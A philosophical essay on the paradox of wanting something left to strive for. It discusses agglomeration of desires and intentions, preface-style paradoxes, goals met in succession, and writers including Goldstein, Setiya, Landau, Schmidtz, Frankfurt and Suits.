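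The remaining option is to give up part of classical logic, which Jerzak does. He holds that it is indeterminate whether Mal gets what she wants, and likewise for Ben, although the statements connecting their desires are still true. If a claim may be indeterminate, one can't suppose it, derive a contradiction and conclude that it is false. Clara does this between steps 3 and 4, so on Jerzak's view she can't deduce the exam result. He accepts this change mainly because it also deals with the liar paradox, which comes from sentences such as "This sentence is false". Someone who keeps classical logic needs separate explanations for the liar paradox and the paradox about desires.

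### Which goals can safely be on the list?

In Clara's original case, the publisher and the examiner decide whether her goals are met, and that determines whether D₁ is met. Whether D₁ is met does not affect what happens with the novel or the exam. Skow's man is different, because satisfying his desire to be badly off raises his well-being, which he wants to be low.

But this depends on what the goals are as well as on their level. Suppose Clara also wants her son to get whatever he most wants. This is a first-order desire, since it isn't about her own desires. Suppose also that her son, who knows that she dreads having nothing to strive for, most wants D₁ to be met. If all of her other goals are met, D₁ is met exactly when her son doesn't get what he most wants, which is exactly when D₁ is unmet. The contradiction returns, even though Clara and her son both mean well.

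So Clara has to leave off D₁'s list both D₁ itself and any goal that depends on D₁ through somebody else's desires. This excludes very little in practice. If a mother wants her son to get what he most wants, and that is a bicycle, her goal doesn't depend on D₁ and needn't be excluded.

### Wanting something left to want

The restriction has a drawback, because Clara might want more than an unmet goal. She might want always to have something left to want, counting desires of every level.

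Anyone who has D₁ automatically has an unmet desire, because either one of her goals is unmet or D₁ itself is. She could also have D without contradiction, because some other desire of hers will be unmet whatever happens. But this suggests that the broader wish is too easily satisfied. Once Clara has reached all her goals, the only thing left for her to want is a goal she hasn't reached, which is close to boredom as Schopenhauer described it. People who ask for something left to want are hoping for a goal, not just the wish for one, and D₁ expresses this better than D does.

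One could rule out self-applying desires with a strict hierarchy. In the version that Bacon and colleagues trace to Bertrand Russell, propositions come in levels. Those at level 0 might concern only earth, air, fire and water, those at level 1 can also concern propositions at level 0, and so on. Clara could then want some desire at or below a given level to be unmet, but she could never have a wish about all of her desires at once. Prior objects that such rules forbid far more than the paradoxes require. If some other Cretan has said something false, a Cretan can say without paradox that not everything Cretans say is true. Similarly, Clara's D was harmless when every publisher rejected her novel.

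The hierarchy also doesn't remove every puzzle. Bacon and colleagues note that it seems possible to think one or more level-0 propositions, all with the same truth value as "every level-0 proposition I am thinking is false", although this is impossible. They count this against the hierarchy. The corresponding fact about Clara, that D₁ and her goals can't all be met or all be unmet, is less mysterious because it is just the conflict she started with.

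Williamson is drawn to a milder separation, which keeps logic unchanged and instead splits attitudes such as thinking into several relations. Applied to desire, this would mean that wanting covers several subtly different relations, and that Clara wants something in one sense but, in another sense, wants it to be unmet. This is close to the proposed resolution of the striving paradox, but Williamson's reasons concern keeping logic simple rather than how people are motivated. He also grants that he hasn't explained why Prior's theorem looks false.

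Jerzak's view seems better than Prior's as an account of D itself, because it doesn't make Clara's desires depend on what is in the envelope. But it would be a poor account of someone who wanted something left to strive for, has now reached all her goals, and is unhappy about it. Whether she got her wish is determinate. If her wish was D₁, she didn't get it, and we can say so without changing logic or denying that anyone could have D.

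## Can someone want each goal met without wanting all of them met?

Clara's desire D₁, that at least one of her first-order desires be unmet, is self-consistent, but it can't be met if both of her goals are met. Making a desire second-order changes what it is about, but there is still no possible world in which she gets everything she wants.

The simplest case has a single goal. Suppose a man wants to finish building a boat. He also wants to have this desire without ever finishing the boat. The further desire is second-order, but it can't be met together with the first, because it requires that he never finish the boat.

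Suppose a woman has n goals, which she could achieve in any combination, and she keeps them all whatever happens. She also wants at least one of them to go unmet, which gives her n + 1 desires. If we leave out this last desire, she can satisfy the rest by achieving every goal. If we leave out one of the goals, she can satisfy the rest by achieving every goal except that one. She can therefore satisfy any n of her desires together, but never all n + 1. The share of her desires that must go unmet shrinks as she adds goals. With a hundred goals, she can satisfy 100 of her 101 desires, while the boatbuilder can satisfy only one of two.

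A woman with a hundred goals can also want at least one of them to go unmet without wanting any particular one to go unmet, just as someone who runs a raffle can want somebody to win without wanting any particular person to win. This doesn't depend on levels of desire, because the raffle organiser's desires are all first-order. It also doesn't help the boatbuilder, who has only one goal and knows what it is.

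### Is it a fault to have desires that can't all be met?

Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, compares conflicts between desires with conflicts between beliefs. In his sense, two beliefs conflict if they are consistent but some further fact prevents both from being true. Someone might believe that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that the same person is a Conservative. These beliefs are consistent, but no Conservative became a minister then. Most conflicts of desire also depend on the facts. A thirsty, lazy man in a comfortable chair wants to stay seated and wants a drink, and he could have both if the drinks were within reach. He may describe this conflict as wanting both to stay seated and to get up, which makes it sound logically impossible to satisfy both desires.

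Williams then points out two differences between beliefs and desires. A person who discovers that two of her beliefs conflict will tend to hold at least one of them less firmly, because believing something is believing that it is true. Discovering that two desires conflict doesn't by itself weaken either. And once she decides that a belief is false, she no longer has it, whereas a desire she decides against can return, perhaps as a desire for something similar. This fits Bertram's experience as a fan, since thinking it good for his team to lose occasionally doesn't make him hope any less for a win on Saturday.

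In the cases Williams considers standard, however, "it is the world, not logic" that stops someone from satisfying both desires. Whether the woman with n goals is in this position depends on why she wants one of them to go unmet. If she only wants to avoid boredom, then like the man in the chair, she has described the obstacle and not what she is after. She could get everything she wants in a world where complete success didn't bore her. But if she values having an unmet goal for its own sake, no change in the facts would help. Williams grants that some conflicts are like this, or nearly so. The extreme case is ambivalence, where the same features that attract someone to a thing also put them off it.

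His remarks about what happens when people notice a conflict are also psychological. They explain why such desires persist, but a set of desires could persist and still be faulty.

Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a test of consistency for rules to show that a moral theory can allow for dilemmas without being inconsistent. She counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance. "Answer every letter on the day it arrives" and "stop work at six" pass the test. Too many letters may arrive today for someone to follow both rules, but fewer might have come. The woman's desires fail the test if we turn them into rules, because there is no possible world where she can achieve each of her goals and also leave at least one unachieved. Marcus's defence of people in moral dilemmas therefore doesn't extend to her.

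It is less clear that failing this test matters for desires. Rules are supposed to tell people what to do, so a set of rules that nobody could follow is useless. A desire doesn't have to tell anyone what to do. Bertram can't affect the score, so wanting every win and also some defeat doesn't give him an impossible task.

Williams also rejected agglomeration for "ought", so someone who ought to do A and ought to do B might have no obligation to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's description of moral conflict but considers this solution too crude. He proposes keeping agglomeration on the condition that "ought" implies "can", so that it no longer generates obligations to do the impossible.

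A similar compromise about wanting would make things worse for the woman with n goals. It would require her to want two things together whenever she wants each of them and could have both. She could achieve all her goals, so she would have to want to achieve them all. But she could also have an unmet goal while achieving every goal except, say, learning Greek, so she would have to want that combination too, which requires her never to learn Greek. The same argument applies to each of her other goals. The compromise would therefore turn a wish for some unmet goal into a wish against every goal she has. If her original wish is reasonable, agglomeration must sometimes fail for wants even when she could have both things.

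### The preface paradox

David Makinson's "The Paradox of the Preface" (1965) gives a well-known argument that agglomeration fails for beliefs. Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, presents it with a historian who has written a long and careful book. She has checked every claim in the book and believes each one, but she admits in the preface that at least one of them is false. This admission seems reasonable, yet her beliefs can't all be true, for the same reason that the n + 1 desires can't all be met.

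Many philosophers respond that she doesn't have to believe that the book's claims are all true. They explain this in terms of degrees of belief, which should obey the laws of probability. If the book contains 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. She can be nearly certain of each claim and still think the book probably contains a mistake.

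Goldstein argues that the same thing can happen with intentions. He considers two norms that many writers accept:

- **Noncontradiction:** one ought not to intend to do something and also intend not to do it.
- **Agglomeration:** one ought not to intend A and intend B without intending A and B together.

His first counterexample is Sam, who spends a day working out 100 New Year's resolutions. Each seems right to her, and they are all compatible. But she knows that she occasionally resolves to do something that would be very bad for her. An omniscient demon assures her that at least one of the 100 is so bad that carrying them all out would be worse than not doing so. The demon offers to thwart that one, without telling her which, and gives her a button that cancels the offer. Sam accepts. She adds to her list that she will not press the button and that one of the 100 is to be thwarted.

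The second is Susan, who wants to visit 20 cathedrals in Europe, each of which charges for admission. She plans when and how to get to each one, then finds she can afford only 19 tickets. She isn't worried, because cathedrals sometimes close for special events and transport workers sometimes strike, and she is quite sure something will keep her out of one of them. She keeps all 20 plans and also plans to skip at least one cathedral.

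If Sam and Susan followed Agglomeration, they would intend to do everything on their lists. But they also intend to leave something on their lists undone, so they would then violate Noncontradiction. As things are, no two of their intentions contradict each other. They violate only a stronger norm, which forbids intending a set of actions that one couldn't perform together.

Goldstein supports the judgement that Sam and Susan are rational by connecting intentions with beliefs. It is irrational to intend something while believing that doing it is worse than not doing it. Sam believes that keeping each resolution is better than breaking it, but that keeping all 100 is worse than breaking at least one. She would therefore be irrational to agglomerate her intentions into an intention to keep all 100. It is also irrational to intend what one believes to be impossible, and Susan believes that she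 can make each visit but not all 20.

### Intentions that come in degrees

Goldstein explains this by proposing that intentions come in degrees, as beliefs do, and that a rational person's degrees of intention obey the laws of probability. Someone intends something outright if she intends it to a high enough degree. He suggests measuring the degree by how strongly she is disposed to do it, to look for means to it and not to reconsider it. The strength of each disposition is the proportion of relevant possible cases in which she behaves that way. A rational person therefore can't intend to do two things together to a higher degree than she intends to do either one, and her degree of intention to do 100 things together may be very low. Sam can intend outright to keep each resolution and also intend outright not to keep them all.

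How many goals this takes depends on the threshold for intending outright. A person who intends each of n goals and also intends not to achieve them all has n + 1 intentions. At most n of these succeed in any possible world, so by the laws of probability their degrees can't add up to more than n, and at least one must have a degree no higher than n/(n + 1). If outright intention requires a degree of at least 0.9, she needs at least nine goals to hold all these intentions outright. Susan's 20 visits allow a threshold of up to about 0.95, and Sam's 100 resolutions allow one of up to about 0.99. On Goldstein's account, the threshold depends on how bad it is to intend something that conflicts with one's aims, compared with how good it is to intend something that fits them. At a threshold of 0.9, intending something that conflicts is nine times as bad as intending something that fits is good.

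Goldstein also mentions a difficulty that is especially relevant to people who like to strive. Someone may be fully committed to doing something extremely hard, even though she would succeed in only a few of the relevant cases. Her intention would count as weak if its strength were measured partly by success. One could count attempts instead, though Goldstein notes that this complicates his argument that degrees of intention obey the laws of probability. Counting attempts would also remove the conflict in a different way, because a novelist can try to finish every book she has planned while hoping that she won't finish all of them.

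### The dispute over agglomeration

The best-known defence of agglomeration comes from Michael Bratman, who thinks of intentions as parts of plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that it is irrational to intend A and intend B if one couldn't rationally intend both together. People plan so that they can coordinate with others and with their future selves, and they do this best if their plans are consistent. In one of his examples, someone playing a video game with two targets knows she can't hit both, but aims at each in the hope of hitting one. Bratman says she doesn't intend to hit either target, only to try.

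Goldstein finds this plausible for two targets but less so as the number grows. Susan has worked out how to get to every cathedral on her list, so it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't intend to visit any of them. Some of Bratman's other critics argue that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency, while others, like Goldstein, appeal to partial intentions. A more radical group denies that there are any such requirements beyond the reasons for acting one way or another.

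In "The Calendar Paradox" (2016), Sam Shpall independently described a case very similar to Susan's, in which an agent intends a series of actions while believing that she can't perform them all. One way out is to allow that people can intend things they believe they won't do. Goldstein points out that this wouldn't help with his own cases, because Sam and Susan intend, rather than merely expect, that not everything on their lists will happen. People who want something left to strive for are more like Sam and Susan, because the striving paradox comes from wanting some goals to go unmet, not merely from predicting that they will.

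Goldstein himself later defended agglomeration, with Beddor, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*. They hold that someone intends a thing only if it happens in every outcome compatible with her intentions and bears on what she is deciding about. If she intends to ski at Zermatt and intends to ski at Chamonix, she does both in all of those outcomes, so she intends to do both. In support, they note that it sounds strange to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and intends to ski at Chamonix this winter, but doesn't intend to ski at both. They acknowledge in a footnote that the preface cases give some reason to resist this conclusion. If Ana has plans for 15 resorts and knows that she usually tries to fit in too much, it sounds much less strange to say that she doesn't intend to ski at all of them.

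Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, says it is controversial whether violating agglomeration is a mistake. He adds that some people might adopt agglomeration as an ideal and criticise one another for falling short of it, while others might decide on reflection to disregard it.

Even if agglomeration holds for intentions, it might not hold for desires. Beddor and Goldstein argue that desires obey weaker norms in other respects. For instance, a man watching football on television can want the Jaguars to win but can't intend it, since he knows he can't influence the result. They also discuss Al, who wants to go to a concert but doesn't want to take the long drive that will probably make him car-sick, even though he knows it's the only way to get there. This seems like an ordinary state of mind. But he would be irrational if he intended to go to the concert and didn't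 intend to take the drive.

Bratman's reason for demanding consistency also applies less to desires than to intentions, because people can want things without planning on them. On one account that Beddor and Goldstein mention, wanting something means expecting more value if it happens than if it doesn't. On that account, a person can want each of her goals met and also want at least one to go unmet. Bertram's fan can therefore reject agglomeration more easily than a novelist can, because he only has to hope, while she has to decide which books to work on, and her plans need to fit together.

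### Wanting to miss out on something good

Sam and Susan also differ from people who want something left to strive for because, like the historian, they would be glad to be rid of their problem. The historian's problem is error. If someone told her which of her claims was false, she would correct it, and if she corrected every error, she could withdraw the admission in her preface. Sam's problem is a bad goal, and she would cross off the terrible resolution if she learned which one it was. Susan's problem is a lack of money, and if she found enough for a twentieth ticket, she would have no reason to plan on skipping a cathedral.

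Even if all of a striver's goals were good and within her reach, she would still want one of them to be unmet. If she found out which one, she wouldn't give it up, because then it would no longer be something to strive for. Her desire is therefore different from a wish to guard against her own mistakes. This difference matters particularly for Bertram's version of the paradox, because his stipulation already excludes terrible resolutions. Rational people can protect themselves against their own mistakes, but that doesn't show that a rational person could want to miss out on something good.

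Goldstein comes closer in a footnote, where he observes that Sam's situation might arise without any mistake if her resolutions form an organic unity, a whole whose value isn't the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that each of her 100 resolutions is worthwhile, but that keeping them all would leave her with nothing to do by December. She might then believe that keeping each one is better than breaking it, but that keeping all 100 is worse than breaking at least one. The same beliefs made it rational for the original Sam to accept the demon's offer, and this Sam is a striver.

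But her belief that keeping each resolution is better than breaking it depends on what happens to the others. Suppose she learns that she is certain to keep the first 99. Keeping the last one would then mean keeping all 100, which she thinks is worse than stopping at 99. By her own standards, she no longer has sufficient reason to keep it, though she may still feel drawn to it. She can favour keeping each resolution and oppose keeping them all only as long as she doesn't know that she will keep the other 99.

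Sam's addition to her list is about her actions, and Susan's plan to skip a cathedral is about cathedrals, so neither case depends on the distinction between first- and second-order desires. The proposed resolution of the striving paradox keeps agglomeration and rewrites the wish for an unmet goal. The preface cases suggest rejecting agglomeration and leaving the wish as it is. If agglomeration fails for wants, a person can want each goal met and also want not all of them met, even if both wants are first-order. If it holds, she has to want all her goals met, and a second-order desire for an unmet goal conflicts with that want.

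### One or two goals

Many people care about only a few goals. Clara has two, so she has three desires counting D₁. She can still want one goal or the other to go unmet without wanting either in particular to.

But degrees of intention don't explain Clara's case well. With two goals, the three degrees can't all be higher than 2/3. If she is certain that achieving exactly one goal is best, and doesn't mind which, she would presumably intend each to degree 1/2, which poorly describes a mother who wants her son to pass. The appeal to organic unities is more promising, since Clara might think one success better than two, and two better than none, and still want each success very much. But once a publisher accepts the novel, D₁ can be met only if her son fails. If this horrifies her, she probably never wanted simply that one of her present goals go unmet.

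For the boatbuilder, wanting each of his goals met is the same as wanting all of them met, so rejecting agglomeration doesn't help him. That leaves only Williams's observation that desires can conflict without either giving way. Freud's patient, for example, wanted caviar and also wanted her wish for it to go unfulfilled. The boatbuilder may likewise go on wanting to finish the boat and wanting never to finish it. But he can't rationally intend both, because that would violate even Noncontradiction.

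## Does the conflict disappear if goals are met one after another?

The boatbuilder would be much better off if he wanted to finish this boat and then build another. He could always have a boat to work on and still finish every one he started. His conflict, like that of the woman with n goals, depends on treating a person's goals as a fixed list. In practice, people reach their goals at different times and take up new ones, so a wish for "a life with unmet goals" can mean two things. Let U(g, t) mean that goal g is unmet at time t.

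- At every time, some goal is unmet: ∀t ∃g U(g, t). The person always has a goal she hasn't reached yet, though it needn't always be the same one.
- Some goal is unmet at every time: ∃g ∀t U(g, t). There is a particular goal that she never reaches.

A person can always have an unmet goal without ever failing to meet one, just as a station can have someone waiting on the platform at every hour without anyone waiting there all day. A failure is required only if the same goal stays unmet the whole time.

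### A new goal every quarter

Suppose Rosa makes furniture. She starts a new piece at the beginning of each quarter, and each piece takes her six months.

| Quarter | Starts | Works on | Finishes by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | table | table | nothing |
| April–June | chair | table, chair | table |
| July–September | desk | chair, desk | chair |
| October–December | cabinet | desk, cabinet | desk |

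From April onwards, Rosa always has two unfinished pieces, and as long as she can carry on, she finishes every piece she starts. She can want to finish the table, the chair, and so on, and also want to always have something unfinished. Unlike the woman with n goals, she can satisfy all of her desires.

Even if agglomeration holds for wants, so that Rosa has to want to finish every piece, her desires don't conflict, because she can finish each piece eventually and still always have one in progress. Unlike Freud's patient, who had to forgo the caviar, Rosa has no reason to hold back, because she acts on her wish by starting a cabinet.

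The pieces have to follow one another without gaps. If each piece takes d months and Rosa starts one every s months, she has d/s pieces in progress on average, which here is 6/3 = 2. If each piece took only two months, she would have nothing to work on for one month in every three. The conflict would also return if she couldn't bear to have anything unfinished, so she has to want each piece finished only in due course.

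Schopenhauer's argument about boredom doesn't cover Rosa's case, because she gets each thing she wants but always has some other desire still unmet. He would reply that Rosa still suffers, because she always lacks something. In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) thinks this is an exaggeration. A scientist would rather have solved her problem than not, but that preference can be dispassionate, and she may enjoy each step towards the solution.

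### Hobbes on felicity

Thomas Hobbes thought happiness was this kind of succession. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he denies that there is any greatest good in which a satisfied mind could rest. He says a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses and imagination have stopped. Felicity, his word for happiness in this life, is "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", and getting one thing is only the way to the next. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* quotes another passage from *Leviathan*, which defines felicity as "continuall successe" in obtaining what one desires from time to time. Together, the passages describe Rosa's life much better than the fan's, because they combine a constant supply of desires with success in satisfying them.

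Hobbes explains the progress by saying that a man doesn't want to enjoy something just once, but "to assure forever the way of his future desire". He wants to be able to satisfy whatever he comes to want, which is a desire about desires but not the same one the striver has. Hobbes sees no need for a further desire to go on wanting things, because he thinks people will want things for as long as they live. Kings who have secured their power at home by laws and abroad by wars go on to desire fame, pleasure or flattery. The "desire of power after power" often comes from insecurity, since people can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Someone who strives for that reason would presumably welcome a guarantee that made the striving unnecessary.

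Many interpreters take Hobbes to think that any succession of satisfied desires is enough for happiness, so an ignorant person can be as happy as a philosopher. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* argues that he also requires progress, which is possible only in pleasures of the mind such as learning. Its evidence includes his remark that sensual pleasures please only for the present and make people less curious. Whether or not this is right about Hobbes, striving seems to require something like progress. A person who gets hungry and eats three times a day always has another desire on the way, but people don't usually mean this by having something left to strive for.

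### What is left for second-order desires to do?

Rosa's wants are compatible because different goals can be met at different times, not because the wants are on different levels. A gardener might want something in her garden always to be in bud, and also want every bud to open. Both wants are about plants rather than about other wants, and they are compatible because different buds can open at different times.

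But a second-order desire can explain why someone keeps taking on new goals. Rosa could finish the desk and the cabinet and then stop. If she cared only about the pieces she had already begun, she would have no reason to mind stopping. She would mind only if she wanted to have further goals, whatever they turned out to be. This is a desire about having desires, much like the one Schopenhauer found in bored people, and it doesn't require any of her goals to fail. So the proposed resolution is right that her wish is second-order, but wrong if it says that the wish is compatible with her goals for that reason.

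### Defeats, deaths and shortages

Meeting goals one after another doesn't remove the conflict for Bertram's fan, because a lost match can't be won later, even if the team wins the next ten. An unbeaten team would give him an open goal every week, since there would always be another match to win. But it would bore Bertram, who wants some goals to fail as well as some to remain open.

If he only wanted each result to be in doubt until the end, he should expect defeats without wanting them. Even a team with an independent 90% chance of winning each match would have less than a 2% chance of winning all 38 matches in a season.

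Whether a goal has failed can also depend on how one describes it. In politics, another of Bertram's examples, a party that loses one election may win the next. Many supporters want their party both to win the current election and to govern some day, and after a loss the first goal has failed but the second is still open.

Death is a problem even for Rosa. Suppose she keeps up her routine for forty years and dies in the middle of the last quarter, having started 160 pieces and finished 158. Anyone who has an unmet goal at every moment of life, including the last, has at least one goal that stays unmet for as long as they live. Rosa could avoid this by taking on no new work near the end, but then she would have nothing left to do once she had finished.

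Some goals can be met after a person dies. If an apprentice finishes Rosa's last two pieces, her desire for them to be completed is met, although her desire to complete them herself is not. Her failures also differ from the fan's defeats because she never wanted to fail. With another six months she would have finished both pieces and started two more.

A person may also run out of worthwhile goals before they die. At 20, John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for could happen at once, and found that he would not. Setiya points out that Mill's goals were remedies for suffering and injustice, so a just society would have left him with nothing to do. Creating new problems would not solve this. Aristotle remarks that a man who turned his friends into enemies in order to have battles would seem murderous, and Setiya adds that it would be insane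 for Mill to foster injustice in order to have something to reform. But some worthwhile goals, such as composing music, are not remedies, and people have reason to pursue them even when nothing is wrong.

### Setiya's objection to a life of projects

Setiya doesn't think an endless supply of goals would have cured Mill. The midlife crisis he describes affects people who still see good reasons for what they do, and who may well be succeeding, but who find the succession of achievements empty. He blames this on caring too much about telic activities, which aim at an end point, such as writing an essay or getting a promotion. Finishing such a project removes something that gave the person's life meaning, as if one were to make friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". Moving on to another project doesn't help, because the person will try to finish that one too, and living forever wouldn't help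 either.

Setiya's remedy is to care more about atelic activities, which people can stop but can't complete, such as going for a walk, spending time with friends or studying philosophy. He doesn't ask anyone to give up projects. Friends who meet to build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium could instead build it as a way to spend time together. He also counts continuing to appreciate past achievements as an atelic activity.

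Setiya's account competes with the proposed resolution of the striving paradox, on which people want some of their goals to be unmet. Setiya thinks they lack an activity that success doesn't end. A woman out for a walk is already doing what she wants and can keep doing it. She may also want to walk for another hour, which is an open desire, but she doesn't need to lack anything to have something to do. Setiya can agree that Rosa's wants are compatible, since his objection is that she could satisfy all of them and still find her life empty.

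Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, replies that people don't lose a project when they finish it. A philosophy degree helps someone choose better problems and solve them better. Rosa's chair may be better because she made the table first. This is a good answer to the charge that finishing projects removes them from one's life, but it is less helpful to someone who has stopped making progress. Kauppinen accepts that many people feel they have reached this point in midlife, when an academic's third or fourth book changes her life less than her first did.

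Kauppinen's objections to Setiya's remedy are less convincing. He describes a slacker who gives up his career to smoke weed and hang out with friends, and argues that such a life would give him little to be proud of. But Setiya doesn't recommend that life. Kauppinen also argues that a philosopher can't work seriously on a problem for the sake of doing philosophy while believing that it makes no difference whether she solves it. Setiya, however, holds that completing a project can be valuable in itself. This second objection is stronger against Setiya's suggestion, made "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", that in an ideal life people could treat projects purely as means.

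Kauppinen adds that a futile goal makes the work done for it futile too, and that an accountant who uses complex mathematics to defraud pensioners can't give her life meaning by concentrating on the mathematics. That seems true, but fraud is a bad goal, whereas Setiya objects to the scientist's goal only because she can complete it.

Kauppinen's own view allows for activities with no end point, provided they serve some value beyond themselves. Someone who digs a canal is finished once it is dug, but someone who looks after abandoned dogs has to keep doing it well or find a successor. Running a dog shelter can give a person purpose for decades without any of her goals having to fail.

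Setiya also concedes that people can't simply do philosophy; they have to read a particular book or work on a particular problem. This brings him closer to Rosa, because even someone who follows his advice keeps needing new projects. In this respect, his remedy supplements a succession of goals instead of replacing it.

### Goals that nobody can finish

Levy, in *Downshifting and meaning in life* (2005), is more favourable to projects. Downshifters work less to have more time for friends, family and personal development. Levy agrees that these give life meaning, but argues that only certain kinds of work can make it superlatively meaningful, namely projects with the right structure that serve goods beyond ourselves. As Kauppinen explains, Levy emphasises open-ended goals that people can't exhaust and may not be able to define in advance. Kauppinen illustrates this structure with practising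 an instrument, where learning one technique always leaves more to learn.

Levy's proposal supplements the idea of meeting goals one after another, because an open-ended activity keeps supplying new ones. Whether such an activity also involves a failed goal depends on what the person wants. A pilgrim who halves her distance from a shrine every year gets to within half of the original distance, then a quarter, then an eighth, and always has another such goal ahead of her. None of her goals fails if she only wants to keep getting closer, but if she also wants to arrive, that goal is never met. Similarly, a violinist who only wants to keep improving has no failed goal, but one who wants to play perfectly probably does.

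In *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* (2022), Glasgow responds to Levy and others by arguing that especially significant projects don't add extra meaning to a life. Other critics say that loving relationships can be as meaningful as any work, and that inexhaustible goals make meaning more secure without making it greater. These objections concern how much meaning such work provides, but someone afraid of running out of goals may care mostly about how secure that meaning is.

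In *The Paradox of the End*, Landau (1995) comes close to describing the striving paradox. He argues that people should try to reach their goals, because trying gives their lives purpose, but should try not to reach them, because success takes that purpose away. His argument is strongest for someone with a single goal. When Rosa finishes the table, she loses one purpose but still has the chair to make, so she has no reason to avoid finishing the table.

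Landau finds several ways of coping with the problem in philosophy and religion. One is to adopt an end that people can approach forever but never reach, such as wisdom in Plato or closeness to God in the monotheistic religions. This competes with the resolution, because it provides a lifelong unmet goal without a second-order desire for one. But people who know they will never reach an end can't rationally intend to reach it, only to get closer. Other ways include acting from duty, whatever the result, and treating an activity as its own end, which resembles Setiya's remedy. Landau also includes determinism, according to which people pursue their ends because they must, though he admits that this may make them feel like automata.

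Landau illustrates the problem with a new ending to the myth of Sisyphus. One day the stone stays at the top of the hill. Sisyphus rests and enjoys the view, but he gradually becomes restless and pushes the stone down so that he can start again. Kauppinen's point about cumulative projects applies here too, since Sisyphus gains nothing from one climb that improves the next, while Rosa does learn from her work. But Landau also worries about why Sisyphus wants the stone at the top. He argues that if people choose their ends only to have something to do, the ends stop mattering to them once they realise this, and then no longer give them a purpose. Always having furniture to make won't protect Rosa from this unless she also cares about the furniture.

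## Can someone who wants to have unmet goals still want each goal for itself?

Suppose Rosa starts building a cabinet in October because she can't bear an empty workshop. She then seems to want the cabinet as a means to having something to do. People swap a mere means for anything that works as well, and get rid of it if it gets in the way. If the cabinet were only a means, Rosa shouldn't mind if it burned in December, provided she had another piece to begin. She might also be tempted to loosen a joint on the last evening, since finishing the cabinet would leave her with less to do. Someone who did that would not want to finish the cabinet in any ordinary sense, so it would be false that she wants each of her goals met.

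### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. He begins with three familiar kinds of end. Running two miles is a final end for someone who wants just to be out running, and an instrumental end for someone who runs to be healthy. It is a constitutive end for someone who wants exercise and for whom the run is the exercise.

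He then adds maieutic ends, named after Socrates's method of teaching, which people compare to midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. As a teenager, Kate wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She chooses surgery, goes to medical school and comes to want to be a surgeon as an end in itself. Choosing surgery achieved her earlier end, but she doesn't operate in order to settle on a career, because she has already settled on one. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she can outgrow her teenage wish to settle on a career and still have her reasons for being a surgeon.

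Someone might object that choosing surgery as a final end means judging it good in itself, so Kate must have the same reason for choosing it as for pursuing it. Schmidtz replies that this is a claim about human psychology, not a truth by definition, and that his own case counts against it. He cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help his career, and he finds it implausible that he must therefore lose the desire to write when he retires. Another objection is that Kate never stops wanting a career and keeps working for the sake of having one. Schmidtz accepts that some people work only to keep busy, but he distinguishes valuing something from pursuing it. He always values his car, but he would pursue it only if the parking brake failed and it rolled down the hill.

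Schmidtz has more difficulty with what he calls the overarching maieutic end, which is to find things to live for. People can always have more to live for, so this end may persist, and Kate might be pursuing everything else for its sake. It is also the maieutic end that most resembles a wish for something to strive for. He answers that if Kate were devoted to her husband only as a means of having someone to live for, she could start looking for someone else after his death. She can't, because she misses him in particular. One can apply the same test to Rosa. If the fire upsets her even though the wood for a desk is already on her bench, she wanted the cabinet and not just something to make.

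Rosa's situation still differs from Kate's. Kate settles on a career that can last, so her wish to find one returns only if she turns against surgery. Rosa's wish for something to make may return whenever she finishes a piece, and she can foresee this while she works. But Schmidtz also observes that the need for things to live for pushes Kate to make choices but doesn't guide them the way her decision to be a surgeon does. If Rosa wishes only to have goals, that wish gives her a reason to start a desk but no reason to damage the cabinet. She would have a reason to damage it if she wished for the cabinet itself to stay unfinished.

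The wish for a challenge can affect which goals people choose. Schmidtz mentions builders of model ships, who want the finished ship to be beautiful but also want the work to be delicate and intricate. They would see no point in a ship that took a moment to assemble. Their wish for intricate work is a reason to choose a complicated model, but it gives them no reason to hinder their own work once they have begun.

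### Why it helps to care about the goal

Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, gives a reason why people who want something to strive for shouldn't treat their goals as mere means. A thing is ordinarily useful as a means to some other end. Frankfurt argues that final ends are useful too, because someone who cared about nothing for its own sake would find nothing worth doing. But they are useful in this way only to someone who wants them for their own sake. If Rosa wanted the cabinet only to keep herself busy, she would run into the problem Landau raised.

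The value of a goal and the value of pursuing it can also differ. Schmidtz quotes an example from the essay in which a person could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life with only this to do would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. Someone choosing a goal can therefore reasonably consider both how good the result would be and what the work would be like.

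Frankfurt also thinks people can't choose their final ends from nothing, because they can't ask how to live unless they already care about something. If Rosa has no interest in stamps, deciding to collect them would keep her busy but would hardly give her a goal to strive for.

All this explains why it would be good for Rosa to want the cabinet for itself, but it doesn't show that she can come to want it because that would be good for her. Games suggest that people can quickly do something very similar.

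### Trying to win for the sake of the game

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, illustrates the definition with a marathon. Runners usually have no interest in being at the finish line as such, or they would take a taxi. Suits calls a goal "pre-lusory" if it can be described without mentioning how players achieve it, such as getting a ball through a hoop in basketball. The constitutive rules forbid easy ways of doing this, such as using a ladder, and the "lusory" goal is to get the ball through the hoop within the rules. Players have the lusory attitude if they accept the goal and the rules for the sake of the activity these make possible. Nguyen thinks the definition describes one important kind of game well, but not every kind, since some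 role-playing games have no obstacles.

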